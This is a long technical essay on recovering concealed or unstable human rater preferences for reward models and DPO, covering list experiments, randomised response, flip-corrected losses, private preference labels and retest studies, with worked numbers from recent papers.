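$$\hat\pi = \bar D + (1-\bar D)\left(\bar Y_{\text{long}}^{\text{no}} - \bar Y_{\text{short}}^{\text{no}}\right)$$

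If 30% of 1,000 raters admit the behaviour, and the lists suggest that 7% of the rest also engage in it, the total is $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.07$, or 34.9%. The standard error falls from 6.3 points to about 5.5. The number of raters needed to detect 5 points of concealment falls from 12,500 to about 8,800, or to about 4,400 if two lists are also used.

Asking both questions also allows the check that Coppock's data failed, which is that the list estimate should be 100% among people who say yes to the direct question. A second check is whether answers to the direct question depend on which list people saw. If they do, the list has influenced those answers. Asking the direct question first avoids this, but it tells raters what the list is about. Aronow and colleagues randomized the order in their experiment. The assumption that nobody confesses falsely may also fail with tired raters, because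 some will click "yes" without reading, which makes the estimate too high.

A company with only 40 contractors might instead give each of them a list after every comparison. With 300 lists each, it would have 12,000 counts, although a few unusual contractors could still distort the average. The company could also compare one contractor's counts on long and short lists to estimate how often that person chose the agreeable answer, with a standard error of about 12 points. It could not tell which choices were affected, but a contractor who realised the company could make this estimate would have good reason not to trust the lists.

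### A test on Prolific

The published list experiment closest to a test on raters used workers on Prolific, which supplied participants for PRISM and HUMAINE. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 504 workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help with a study, and gave 1,996 others a double list experiment on the same question. They chose the ordinary statements for the lists after two pilots, and workers had to get a practice count right before starting.

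When asked directly, 11.3% of respondents said they had used AI. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a 95% interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the width of the intervals, the experiment would probably have missed concealment below about 7 or 8 percentage points.

The study also had records of what a separate group of 408 workers actually did. These workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, and they had shared their chat histories and their records of completed studies. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, and no other surveyed workers had, the overall rate would be 43%, three times the list estimate. The comparison is rough because the workers who shared their histories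 were experienced and had volunteered to share them.

Some workers may have lied in both formats, but forgetting is probably a large part of the explanation. The 408 workers had averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of all submissions. Someone who used ChatGPT for one answer two years ago could honestly say they never had. A list experiment removes a reason to lie but doesn't help workers remember, so the two survey methods can produce similar estimates that are both far too low.

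The contrast between 68% of workers and 1% of submissions also shows why wording matters. A question about whether raters have *ever* chosen an answer because it agreed with them could produce an alarmingly high estimate even if nearly all the labels are sound. A question about the last comparison relies less on memory and comes closer to measuring the share of labels affected.

Workers on Prolific may also have had little to hide, since the statement didn't specify whether the study had allowed AI. Students who cheat have more at stake. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that the students concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. A contractor who ignores the guidelines is arguably more like these students than like the Prolific workers.

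### What a developer can do with the result

A list experiment cannot correct individual labels. If a rater reports that two of the five statements are true, the sensitive one may or may not be among them. If the concealed share is 5%, the developer knows that about 50 of 1,000 raters are hiding something, but not which ones. Flipping 5% of the labels at random would mostly turn correct labels into wrong ones.

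The total can still help a developer decide which labels to collect differently. A developer could run separate experiments on a few subjects where raters might feel watched, such as religion, sex and politics. If raters conceal a lot on one subject, the developer could change how those labels are collected, for example by using an outside firm that removes names before passing on the data. Blair and colleagues recommend considering this kind of change before a list experiment, because separating answers from names can reduce the bias without making the estimate noisier. The firm could still pass on each rater's age and education for weighting, as long as the combination doesn't identify anyone.

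In principle, a developer could also test whether new instructions make raters more honest by giving the old instructions to a random half of the raters and the new ones to the rest, then comparing the two list estimates. But each estimate would come from half as many people, and the difference between them would include the errors of both, so the developer would again need about 12,500 raters to detect a change of 10 points.

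The most direct use of a list experiment is to supply a total for a reward model to match. In the example from the first section, 55% of raters truly prefer answer A, but some hide it and the recorded share is 44%. If A is the crude joke and B the polite refusal, the developer could put "I preferred the joke" on a list. The experiment would need about 2,600 raters to detect the 11-point gap. If it gave an estimate of 55%, the developer could add 0.44 to the scores of jokes relative to refusals on that subject, raising the predicted share from 44% to 55%.

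This would correct the average, but a single adjustment is right for every joke only if raters conceal their preferences equally often for all of them. The estimate would also be uncertain. With 2,600 raters, its 95% interval would run from about 47% to 63%, corresponding to a score gap of −0.11 to 0.52. The developer could be fairly sure that raters were hiding their preferences but still not know whether the joke should rank first.

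### Lists given to language models

AI models that act as judges may also answer direct questions the way their training rewarded. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) gave list experiments to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5. The short list had two true statements, such as that dolphins are mammals, and two false ones, such as that the Earth is flat. The long list added a claim that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. Each model answered each version 100 times, with the statements in random order, and reported only how many it agreed with.

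Adding the claim about mass surveillance raised the average count for all three models. The other three claims raised it for Claude and Gemini but not for GPT-5. When Chupilkin asked for a yes or no, Claude rejected all four claims, while Gemini and GPT-5 accepted only the surveillance claim. On a scale from 0 to 100, none of the other three claims scored above 50 for any model.

As a control, Chupilkin also added a false statement, that the Sun rises in the West. It made no detectable difference to any model's count. This shows that the models did not report higher numbers just because the list was longer, as human respondents might.

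The control does not show that the models were hiding their views. A model that classifies the four factual statements correctly will always count two of them as true, so a count of three reveals that it accepted the fifth claim. The list therefore gave the models no privacy. Claude's answers clearly depended on the format of the question, but there are other possible explanations. For instance, "Torture can sometimes be justified" is a weak claim, and a model might treat it as a point of logic when it appears among statements about dolphins but as a request for moral approval when it appears alone. A better control would be a harmless claim in the same form, such as "Lying can sometimes be justified." Chupilkin cautions against treating the results as a model's true beliefs and describes them as tendencies that may affect its output in some contexts.

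The false statement would also be useful with human raters. The developer could add a statement that is almost never true to the short list, such as "I printed both answers before reading them". Both lists would then have five statements, and raters who picked a number at random would average 2.5 on each. If 10% of raters were careless and the true share was zero, the estimate would be zero, instead of 5% without the added statement. If the true share was 35%, the estimate would be 31.5%, so carelessness could still hide some misreporting but would no longer make it appear where there was none.

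## Randomised response and training losses that undo label flips

A list experiment gives a developer a total for a group of raters, but no way to correct their individual answers. In randomised response, a chance device flips some of the answers, so a recorded preference for the crude joke doesn't prove that the rater preferred it. The developer doesn't know which answers the device flipped but does know how often it flips them, and can use that rate to correct the training loss on every comparison.

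### Warner's spinner

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to Group A with a known probability and otherwise to Group B. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group, so a "yes" can come from a member of either group. Warner noted that the statistics are the same if the spinner instead tells people whether to answer truthfully or give the opposite answer.

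Suppose raters answer truthfully with probability $p$ and give the opposite answer otherwise. If a share $\pi$ of them truly prefer answer A, the recorded share is

$$q = p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,\pi$$

and solving for the true share gives Warner's estimator:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q + p - 1}{2p-1}$$

In the running example, 55% of raters prefer the joke. With $p = 0.8$, the recorded share is 53%, and the formula recovers the true share, $(0.53 + 0.8 - 1)/0.6 = 55\%$. At $p = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, because the answers are pure noise.

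Privacy makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is $q(1-q)/[n(2p-1)^2]$, so with 1,000 raters and $p = 0.8$ the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 2.6. That is still far below the 6.3 points for the list experiment in the previous section.

The extra noise is worthwhile only if enough people would otherwise misreport. Warner worked through an example survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to Group A and the spinner has $p = 0.7$. If 10% of Group A would deny belonging to it when asked directly, the average squared error is 60% smaller with the spinner than with the direct question. If 5% would deny it, the error is 36% larger with the spinner. Both figures assume that everyone follows the spinner.

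### The same algebra in a loss

Let $e = 1 - p$ be the flip rate, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the losses on a comparison when the label is A and when it is B. The developer wants corrected losses $c_A$ and $c_B$ that average out to the right value over the device's flips:

$$(1-e)\,c_A + e\,c_B = \ell_A, \qquad (1-e)\,c_B + e\,c_A = \ell_B$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$c_A = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell_A - e\,\ell_B}{1-2e}$$

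and the same for $c_B$ with the labels swapped. The developer takes $1-e$ times the loss on the reported label, subtracts $e$ times the loss on the opposite label, and divides by $1-2e$. With a flip rate of 20%, the multipliers are 1.33 and −0.33. If a rater truly prefers A, the device reports A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the average corrected loss is

$$0.8\,(1.33\,\ell_A - 0.33\,\ell_B) + 0.2\,(1.33\,\ell_B - 0.33\,\ell_A) = \ell_A$$

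These multipliers are Warner's estimator applied to a single rater. If the recorded answer is A, then $q = 1$ and the estimated share for A is 133%. If it is B, the estimate is −33%. Warner acknowledged that estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 100% but considered this unlikely in large samples. Most pairs in preference data have only one label, and the estimate for every such pair falls outside the range. The correction works because the network learns from many similar comparisons, and the errors cancel.

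The correction is possible because the flip rate is set by design. The device flips 20% of labels on jokes and tax advice alike, regardless of the rater or the answer they prefer. The developer can therefore apply the same formula to every example without knowing whether its label is right.

Softening labels, described in the section on weights, resembles undoing flips but has the opposite effect. A developer who expects 20% of labels to be flipped would record each choice as 80% instead of 100%. In the joke example, this moves the recorded 53% to 52%, further from the true 55%.

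Unlike the ordinary loss, the corrected loss can also fall without limit. If a pair has one label and the network scores the chosen answer above the other by $s$, the first term of the loss approaches zero as $s$ grows, while the second approaches $-0.33\,s$. A network that can memorise its labels will therefore keep widening the gap between the scores, including on pairs whose labels the device flipped. Like survey weights, the correction needs early stopping, regularisation, or several labels per pair.

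### Robust DPO

Natarajan and colleagues derived this kind of correction for ordinary classifiers in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to preference data in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). They proved that the corrected DPO loss equals, on average, the loss on clean labels, and noted that the method also works for reward models. They also calculated that training on flipped labels takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to give the same guarantee. Warner's variance grows by the same factor when opinion is evenly split.

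| Flip rate | Multiplier on the reported label | Multiplier on the opposite label | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 27% | 1.58 | −0.58 | 4.7 times |
| 38% | 2.54 | −1.54 | 17 times |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 25 times |

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. An automatic sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, which left 10,000 for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO's reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 when it trained on clean labels. DPO with softened labels scored 0.83, and the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels.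 With a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94, still below the 0.99 reached with clean labels.

The task suited the method because the more positive review was always the better one. Thousands of pairs trained the network toward the same preference, so the effects of the flipped labels could cancel out. With preferences that depend on the prompt, the network would have fewer similar pairs to average over.

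### Private preference labels

Privacy researchers use the same device to stop anyone learning a rater's preference from the data or from the trained model. They measure protection by how far an observer's odds can change. If an observer thinks a rater equally likely to prefer A or B, and the device flips 20% of answers, then seeing A raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is the natural logarithm of that factor, here 1.39, and smaller values mean more privacy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the corresponding flip rate as

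$$e = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\varepsilon)}$$

so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 means 27% flips and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 means 38%.

The largest test, in Jiang, Xiao and colleagues' *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), uses models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their method, PrivDPO, leaves the labels alone and multiplies each example's loss by a random number. This produces exactly the same updates, with the same probabilities, as flipping the labels and applying Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss, although the paper presents PrivDPO as an alternative to randomised response. The paper's randomised-response baseline flips the labels but doesn't correct for the flips, so the comparison tests the effect of the correction.

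They trained on Anthropic's public dataset of about 161,000 comparisons and measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs as the human raters had.

| Model | Flip rate | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, corrected loss | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 38% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 27% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
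| Llama 3.2, 3B | 38% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

At a flip rate of 27%, the corrected loss recovered most of the performance lost to the flips. By the $1/(1-2e)^2$ rule, 161,000 such labels are equivalent to about 34,000 clean ones. At 38%, they are equivalent to fewer than 10,000, and the correction helped less. Most results come from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about one point, so the smallest gain in the table could be due to chance. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare answers from the models trained at 38% flips. For Qwen, it picked the corrected model's answer over the uncorrected model's 69.6% of the time.

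Random flips should shrink the gap between two answers' scores without reversing their order, as in the first section's example, and the results roughly fit this. The score gaps differed much more than the rankings did. With 27% of labels flipped, Qwen's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers was 0.11 with the ordinary loss and 0.32 with the corrected one, compared with 0.39 with the original labels.

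PrivDPO protects raters from people who study the finished model, but the company that trains it still holds the original labels. A rater worried about an employer would need the flip to happen before they submit the answer.

Raters who label many pairs also need more protection. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs that each contain a flattering answer and a blunt one. With 20% flips, the employer cannot be sure of any single choice but can estimate how often the rater prefers flattery, with a standard error of about 8 points. Hiding the overall pattern takes far more noise. If an $\varepsilon$ of 1 has to cover all 100 labels, each label gets 0.01, the flip rate is 49.75%, and the developer needs 40,000 times as many labels as it would without flips. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomised response loses much of its usefulness when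 it has to protect everything a user contributes.

### Flips on top of other errors

An adversary may also alter some labels, either before or after the privacy device flips them. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) and *SquareχPO* (2025) both study these two orders. Zhou and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the error caused by the device's flips shrinks as the data grow, but their error bound keeps a term for the adversary's changes that more data does not reduce.

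The correction magnifies changes made to the labels after the random flips, but not changes made before them. Suppose a device flips 20% of labels at random, and someone changes 5% of all labels from B to A. If they do this before the flips, the final estimate of A's share is 5 points too high. If they do it afterwards, the recorded share rises by 5 points, and the correction divides this by 0.6, making the final estimate 8.3 points too high.

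Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment that trained GPT-2 Large on 1,697 artificial financial questions and used a larger language model as the judge. They altered 10% of the labels and set the randomising device to flip 38%. The trained model beat its starting version 64.4% of the time when the alterations came before the flips and 58.6% when they came after. Without any alterations, the corrected loss won 65.8% of its comparisons and ordinary DPO won 60.4%, but results varied by several points between runs. The starting model had also been trained on the correct answers, so the experiment did not keep the labels private. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the starting model equally on both answers to every prompt.

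### When the raters do the flipping

TRL, an open-source training library, includes the corrected loss as a setting for DPO, and the developer only has to enter a flip rate. This makes it tempting to use the loss on ordinary labels, where raters misreport without being told to and nobody knows the rate.

Chowdhury and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dataset. They tested flip rates from 10% to 40% and chose 10% because it gave the best predictions of held-out labels. The corrected loss then improved a seven-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate by 51.2% over its starting version, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. The 10% rate is therefore a useful training setting, but this doesn't show that 10% of the labels were wrong. The held-out labels came from the same kind of raters, so if people hid a liking for crude jokes in the training data, they hid it in the test data too, and tuning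 would favour the model that best reproduced their false answers.

The difficulty is more basic than the choice of test. For a comparison $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the share who truly prefer A. Let $a(x)$ be the share of those people who report B, and $b(x)$ the share of the others who report A. The recorded share is

$$q(x) = \big(1-a(x)\big)\,\pi(x) + b(x)\,\big(1-\pi(x)\big)$$

If the developer knew $a$ and $b$, and they added up to less than one, the true share would be $(q-b)/(1-a-b)$. The data reveal only $q$, and every value of $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with it. If the proposed true share is above $q$, setting $b = 0$ and $a = 1 - q/\pi$ makes it fit. If it is below, $a = 0$ and $b = (q-\pi)/(1-\pi)$ do the same. All four rows of this table produce the 44% recorded for the joke:

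| True share who prefer the joke | Joke-lovers who report the refusal | Refusal-lovers who report the joke |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 55% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 37% | 0% |

A million more labels would confirm the 44% to several decimal places and leave all four rows standing.

Assumptions can narrow the choice. If raters flip at random, equally often in both directions and less than half the time, a recorded 44% means that fewer than half truly prefer the joke. A constant flip rate might also be detectable in the data. Suppose A's score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's. With 10% flips, raters record A over B and B over C about 80% of the time each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should then beat C 94% of the time, but raters record A over C only 89% of the time. However, disagreement between groups of raters could produce a similar gap, and misreports that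 depend on content may produce no gap at all. If raters' embarrassment lowers the apparent score of every joke by 0.44, the labels still fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the fitted scores are wrong.

Sometimes a limit on the misreport rates is enough to determine which response more raters prefer. If the developer has good reason to think that neither rate exceeds 10%, a recorded share of 44% for the joke implies a true share between 38% and 49%, so most raters still prefer the refusal. If up to 20% of raters who prefer the joke might hide it, the true share could be as high as 55%, and the order is unknown. Evidence for such a limit has to come from outside the labels, such as from a list experiment or a checked sample of answers. Randomised response is another possible source, if it makes raters more honest.

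### Would raters be more candid?

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) tested this on voters against a known referendum result. In 2011, Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted against it. The researchers sampled 2,655 people from 19 counties who had voted, and asked them by phone how they had voted on the amendment.

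The direct question underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most counties. Randomised response came much closer and was less biased than a list experiment. It had more refusals than the other indirect methods, but fewer than the direct question.

This is unusually good evidence, because most studies have no true figure to compare with. But the researchers chose counties where they expected a lot of concealment, and only about 5% of the people they tried to reach took part. Some earlier studies reached sceptical conclusions about the method, and the researchers suggest that their own results differed because they gave people a practice round and a simpler task. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of the method in half a century.

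Paid raters may have more to hide from the company that pays them than voters have from a phone pollster, and they have more reason to doubt its promise of privacy. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2010), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, recommend an on-screen spinner that sometimes tells people to answer truthfully and sometimes dictates a "yes" or "no". They cite research in which respondents preferred computerised versions to paper or face-to-face ones. However, raters cannot check whether the company's software records where the spinner stopped. Throwing their own die would protect them better, but doing so for every comparison would soon become tedious.

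Raters may also ignore the device. Peeters and colleagues explain that people with something to hide fear being found out, and that others dislike giving an answer that makes them look guilty when they have nothing to hide. Suppose 10% of raters always choose the refusal, regardless of the device. With 20% flips, the recorded share for the joke falls from 53% to 47.7%, which the correction turns into 46%. The joke's true support is 55%, so these raters are enough to make the refusal wrongly appear to be the preferred response.

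A developer could measure the effect by giving the device to a random half of the raters and the ordinary interface to the rest. If the joke gets 44% in the ordinary half and a corrected 55% in the other, the difference estimates how much the device changed what raters were willing to report. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,200 raters, fewer than half as many as a list experiment would need. The developer could repeat the comparison on religion, politics and other sensitive subjects, and use the device only where it makes a difference.

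## Asking raters the same question twice

Randomised response and list experiments try to recover a preference that a rater has but does not report, but some raters may have no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. Converse concluded that these people were answering without an opinion, and introduced the term non-attitude.

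Privacy doesn't help when a rater has no opinion, but asking the same question again can at least show, if the answer changes, that the first one meant little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this instability in two existing datasets in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, which is also the source of the first section's greeting example. They argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. The argument is reasonable, but several of their headline figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

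### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and suggest a test and a remedy for each.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Expected sign | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | The score changes when the same item comes back later | Drop the answer or count it less |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | The score changes with the wording, though the meaning stays the same | Ask more carefully |
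| Measurement artifact | A misread answer or a misunderstood task | Illogical scores, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion | The score stays stable | Train on it |

They also suggest reversing the order of the two answers and checking whether a rater takes similar positions on related questions. None of these tests would detect differences in how raters understand "helpful", because each rater may be consistent.

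### Repeated scores in two datasets

PRISM's participants scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The researchers looked for similar items that the same person had scored twice, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people on Prolific to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. The two scores in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%).

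Neither percentage is a clean measure of instability. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater read two different texts and may have had good reason to score them differently. The researchers don't report how many of the 683 pairs had identical text, so we can't calculate how often raters contradicted themselves.

Raters may have scored identical texts close together in time. PRISM showed two answers from the same model to each later message in a conversation. In one published example, a rater scored a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" both 100 and 50. If the model wrote the same reply twice, the rater may have seen both at once and moved the sliders apart because seeing them together encouraged comparison. The difference would still be meaningless, but it wouldn't mean the rater had changed their mind. Raters may also score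 an answer relative to the others on the screen. A plain greeting might get 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to an error message.

In PluriHarms, the researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school records. These four pairs supplied 392 of the 673 cases. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One of those pairs asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Raters gave its two versions average scores of 80 and 65, so as a group they considered one more harmful.

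A difference of 15 points may also be ordinary variation. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Even on texts where they had originally agreed to within 3 points, their scores changed, usually by no more than 25 points.

### Sorting 44 cases

To find out which types of response were behind the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the rater, prompt, answer and model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion. In one case classified as a constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

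All 44 cases had failed the same test, so the researchers sorted them by content, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange. They classified all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving taste, values or creative tasks. This pattern follows largely from how they sorted the cases, though they present it as support for the typology. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Because they looked only at contradictions, the 57% of cases they classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate of the share of all PRISM labels that are non-attitudes.

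### Retesting choices between two answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test. Participants compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one answer. They preferred the same answer in 51, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first rated the answer "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 673 recorded preferences.

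Other tasks give very different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pair again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people were much less consistent when labelling techniques of social influence. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was higher for experts. Some of that change may be learning, since raters who improve at a task will change some of their answers.

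A repeat rate of 68% has at least two explanations. Every rater may have a settled preference but report the wrong answer 20% of the time, so that both reports are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. Alternatively, 36% of raters may always report a settled preference, while the other 64% choose at random and match their earlier choice half the time.

The explanations lead to different corrections. If 55% of recorded choices favour answer A, the first implies that 58% of raters prefer it. The second implies that most raters have no preference and that 64% of the rest prefer A. Asking a third time would not distinguish the explanations, because both predict that 52% of raters would make the same choice all three times.

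### Were the consistent raters harsher?

Random instability leaves A ahead in either case. Instability is a more serious problem if unstable raters also hold different opinions from stable ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this was true in PluriHarms. They split the raters at the median of an inconsistency measure. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

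However, this measure does not use repeated questions. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm, it is

$$\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores for prompts on theme } t}{\text{expected variance of a random set of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who scores a mild privacy question differently from a serious one will look less consistent than a rater who gives every privacy question a 90.

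The link with harshness may also be partly arithmetic, because scores near 100 have little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own typical variance deals with someone who scores everything near 100, since both variances are then small. It doesn't solve the problem for raters who use the whole scale, as in this example of two people who score ten prompts:

| | Five harmless prompts | Five privacy prompts | Inconsistency on privacy |
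|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | all 0 | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 0.45 |
| Harsh rater | all 0 | 70, 85, 100, 100, 100 | 0.08 |

The harsh rater finds each privacy prompt 40 points more harmful but cannot score any above 100, so this person's scores for similar prompts can end up closer together even though nothing suggests that their opinions are more stable. The paper's robustness checks vary how similar two prompts must be and how large a difference counts as inconsistent, but they do not test for this ceiling effect. Measuring consistency on repeated prompts that raters scored near the middle of the scale would be more convincing.

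Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the results in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority label. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, so filtering flipped 11% of labels. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the label for 11 prompts. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

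Some labels would have flipped anyway, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, on which a few raters can decide the majority. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues did not compare their results with those from random halves.

### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their choices. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked and asked them to explain their decision. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps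 as they happened.

Because the swap came after the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. In 69 of the 200 explanations, raters described the answer they had originally chosen without mentioning the swap. Another 42 described the answer swapped in, and 71 were too vague to tell which. Some raters may have forgotten a weak preference, while others may have kept quiet about what looked like a technical fault. Wu lists as future work a test of whether raters would make the same choices again.

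Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, by flipping labels in Anthropic's public dataset. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong, compared with 33% in a model with two billion. Accuracy changed much less, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

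Wu correctly warns that developers who track only accuracy would miss the damage. But much of that damage is the usual shrinkage in score gaps from random flips, which leaves the ranking intact. At a flip rate of 25%, small gaps would halve.

Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Errors on close pairs are a reasonable concern, because people probably contradict themselves most on those pairs. But Wu flipped all the close pairs, while a rater with no preference would choose the better answer about half the time.

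### Richer noise models

If unstable labels are just noise, developers may not need a new typology and could instead extend their existing models of rater error. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but reply that the errors depend systematically on wording and task design, so a noise model would have to represent those patterns explicitly. Behavioural research could help developers decide which patterns to include. Ghafouri and colleagues also doubt that inattention explains the results, since the PluriHarms raters had passed attention checks and scored clear-cut prompts sensibly.

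In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) built a richer noise model for comparisons that several people have judged. For each rater, they estimated the chance of reporting A, B or a tie given each of the three possible true answers. They first estimated the true answer to every comparison, then used those answers to estimate each rater's error rates, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled. They then dropped likely ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

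On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, this raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. A Llama model trained with DPO on the remaining pairs scored 46.6% on one automated benchmark, up from 43.7% with ordinary voting. A Qwen model fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on the same benchmark, though it improved on another. Simply removing the comparisons that raters were least confident about raised the Llama model's score to 45.2%, about half the improvement.

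The method measures reliability by agreement with other raters, not by whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Someone who always prefers blunt answers will look unreliable in a pool that mostly prefers gentle ones. Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few comparisons. Their model assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on every comparison, so it cannot represent the wording effects that worry Ghafouri and colleagues.

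Raters often disagree for reasons other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) groups the causes of disagreement into unclear tasks, differences over style, differences over when a model should refuse, and mistakes. A filter that removes every disputed pair discards all four kinds of disagreement. Keeping these pairs does not fully solve the problem either, because the study found that reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters are divided as when they agree.

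Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by their own consistency would improve a reward model. The benchmark gains Huang and colleagues found don't settle this, because they used a different measure of reliability and trained language models directly.

### Cleaning and weighting together

Demographic weights are unlikely to remove the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency in PluriHarms from raters' age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics, but together these explained almost none of it. Their measure has the problems described earlier, so some groups may still be more stable than others. If all groups are equally stable, reweighting them won't change the average error rate.

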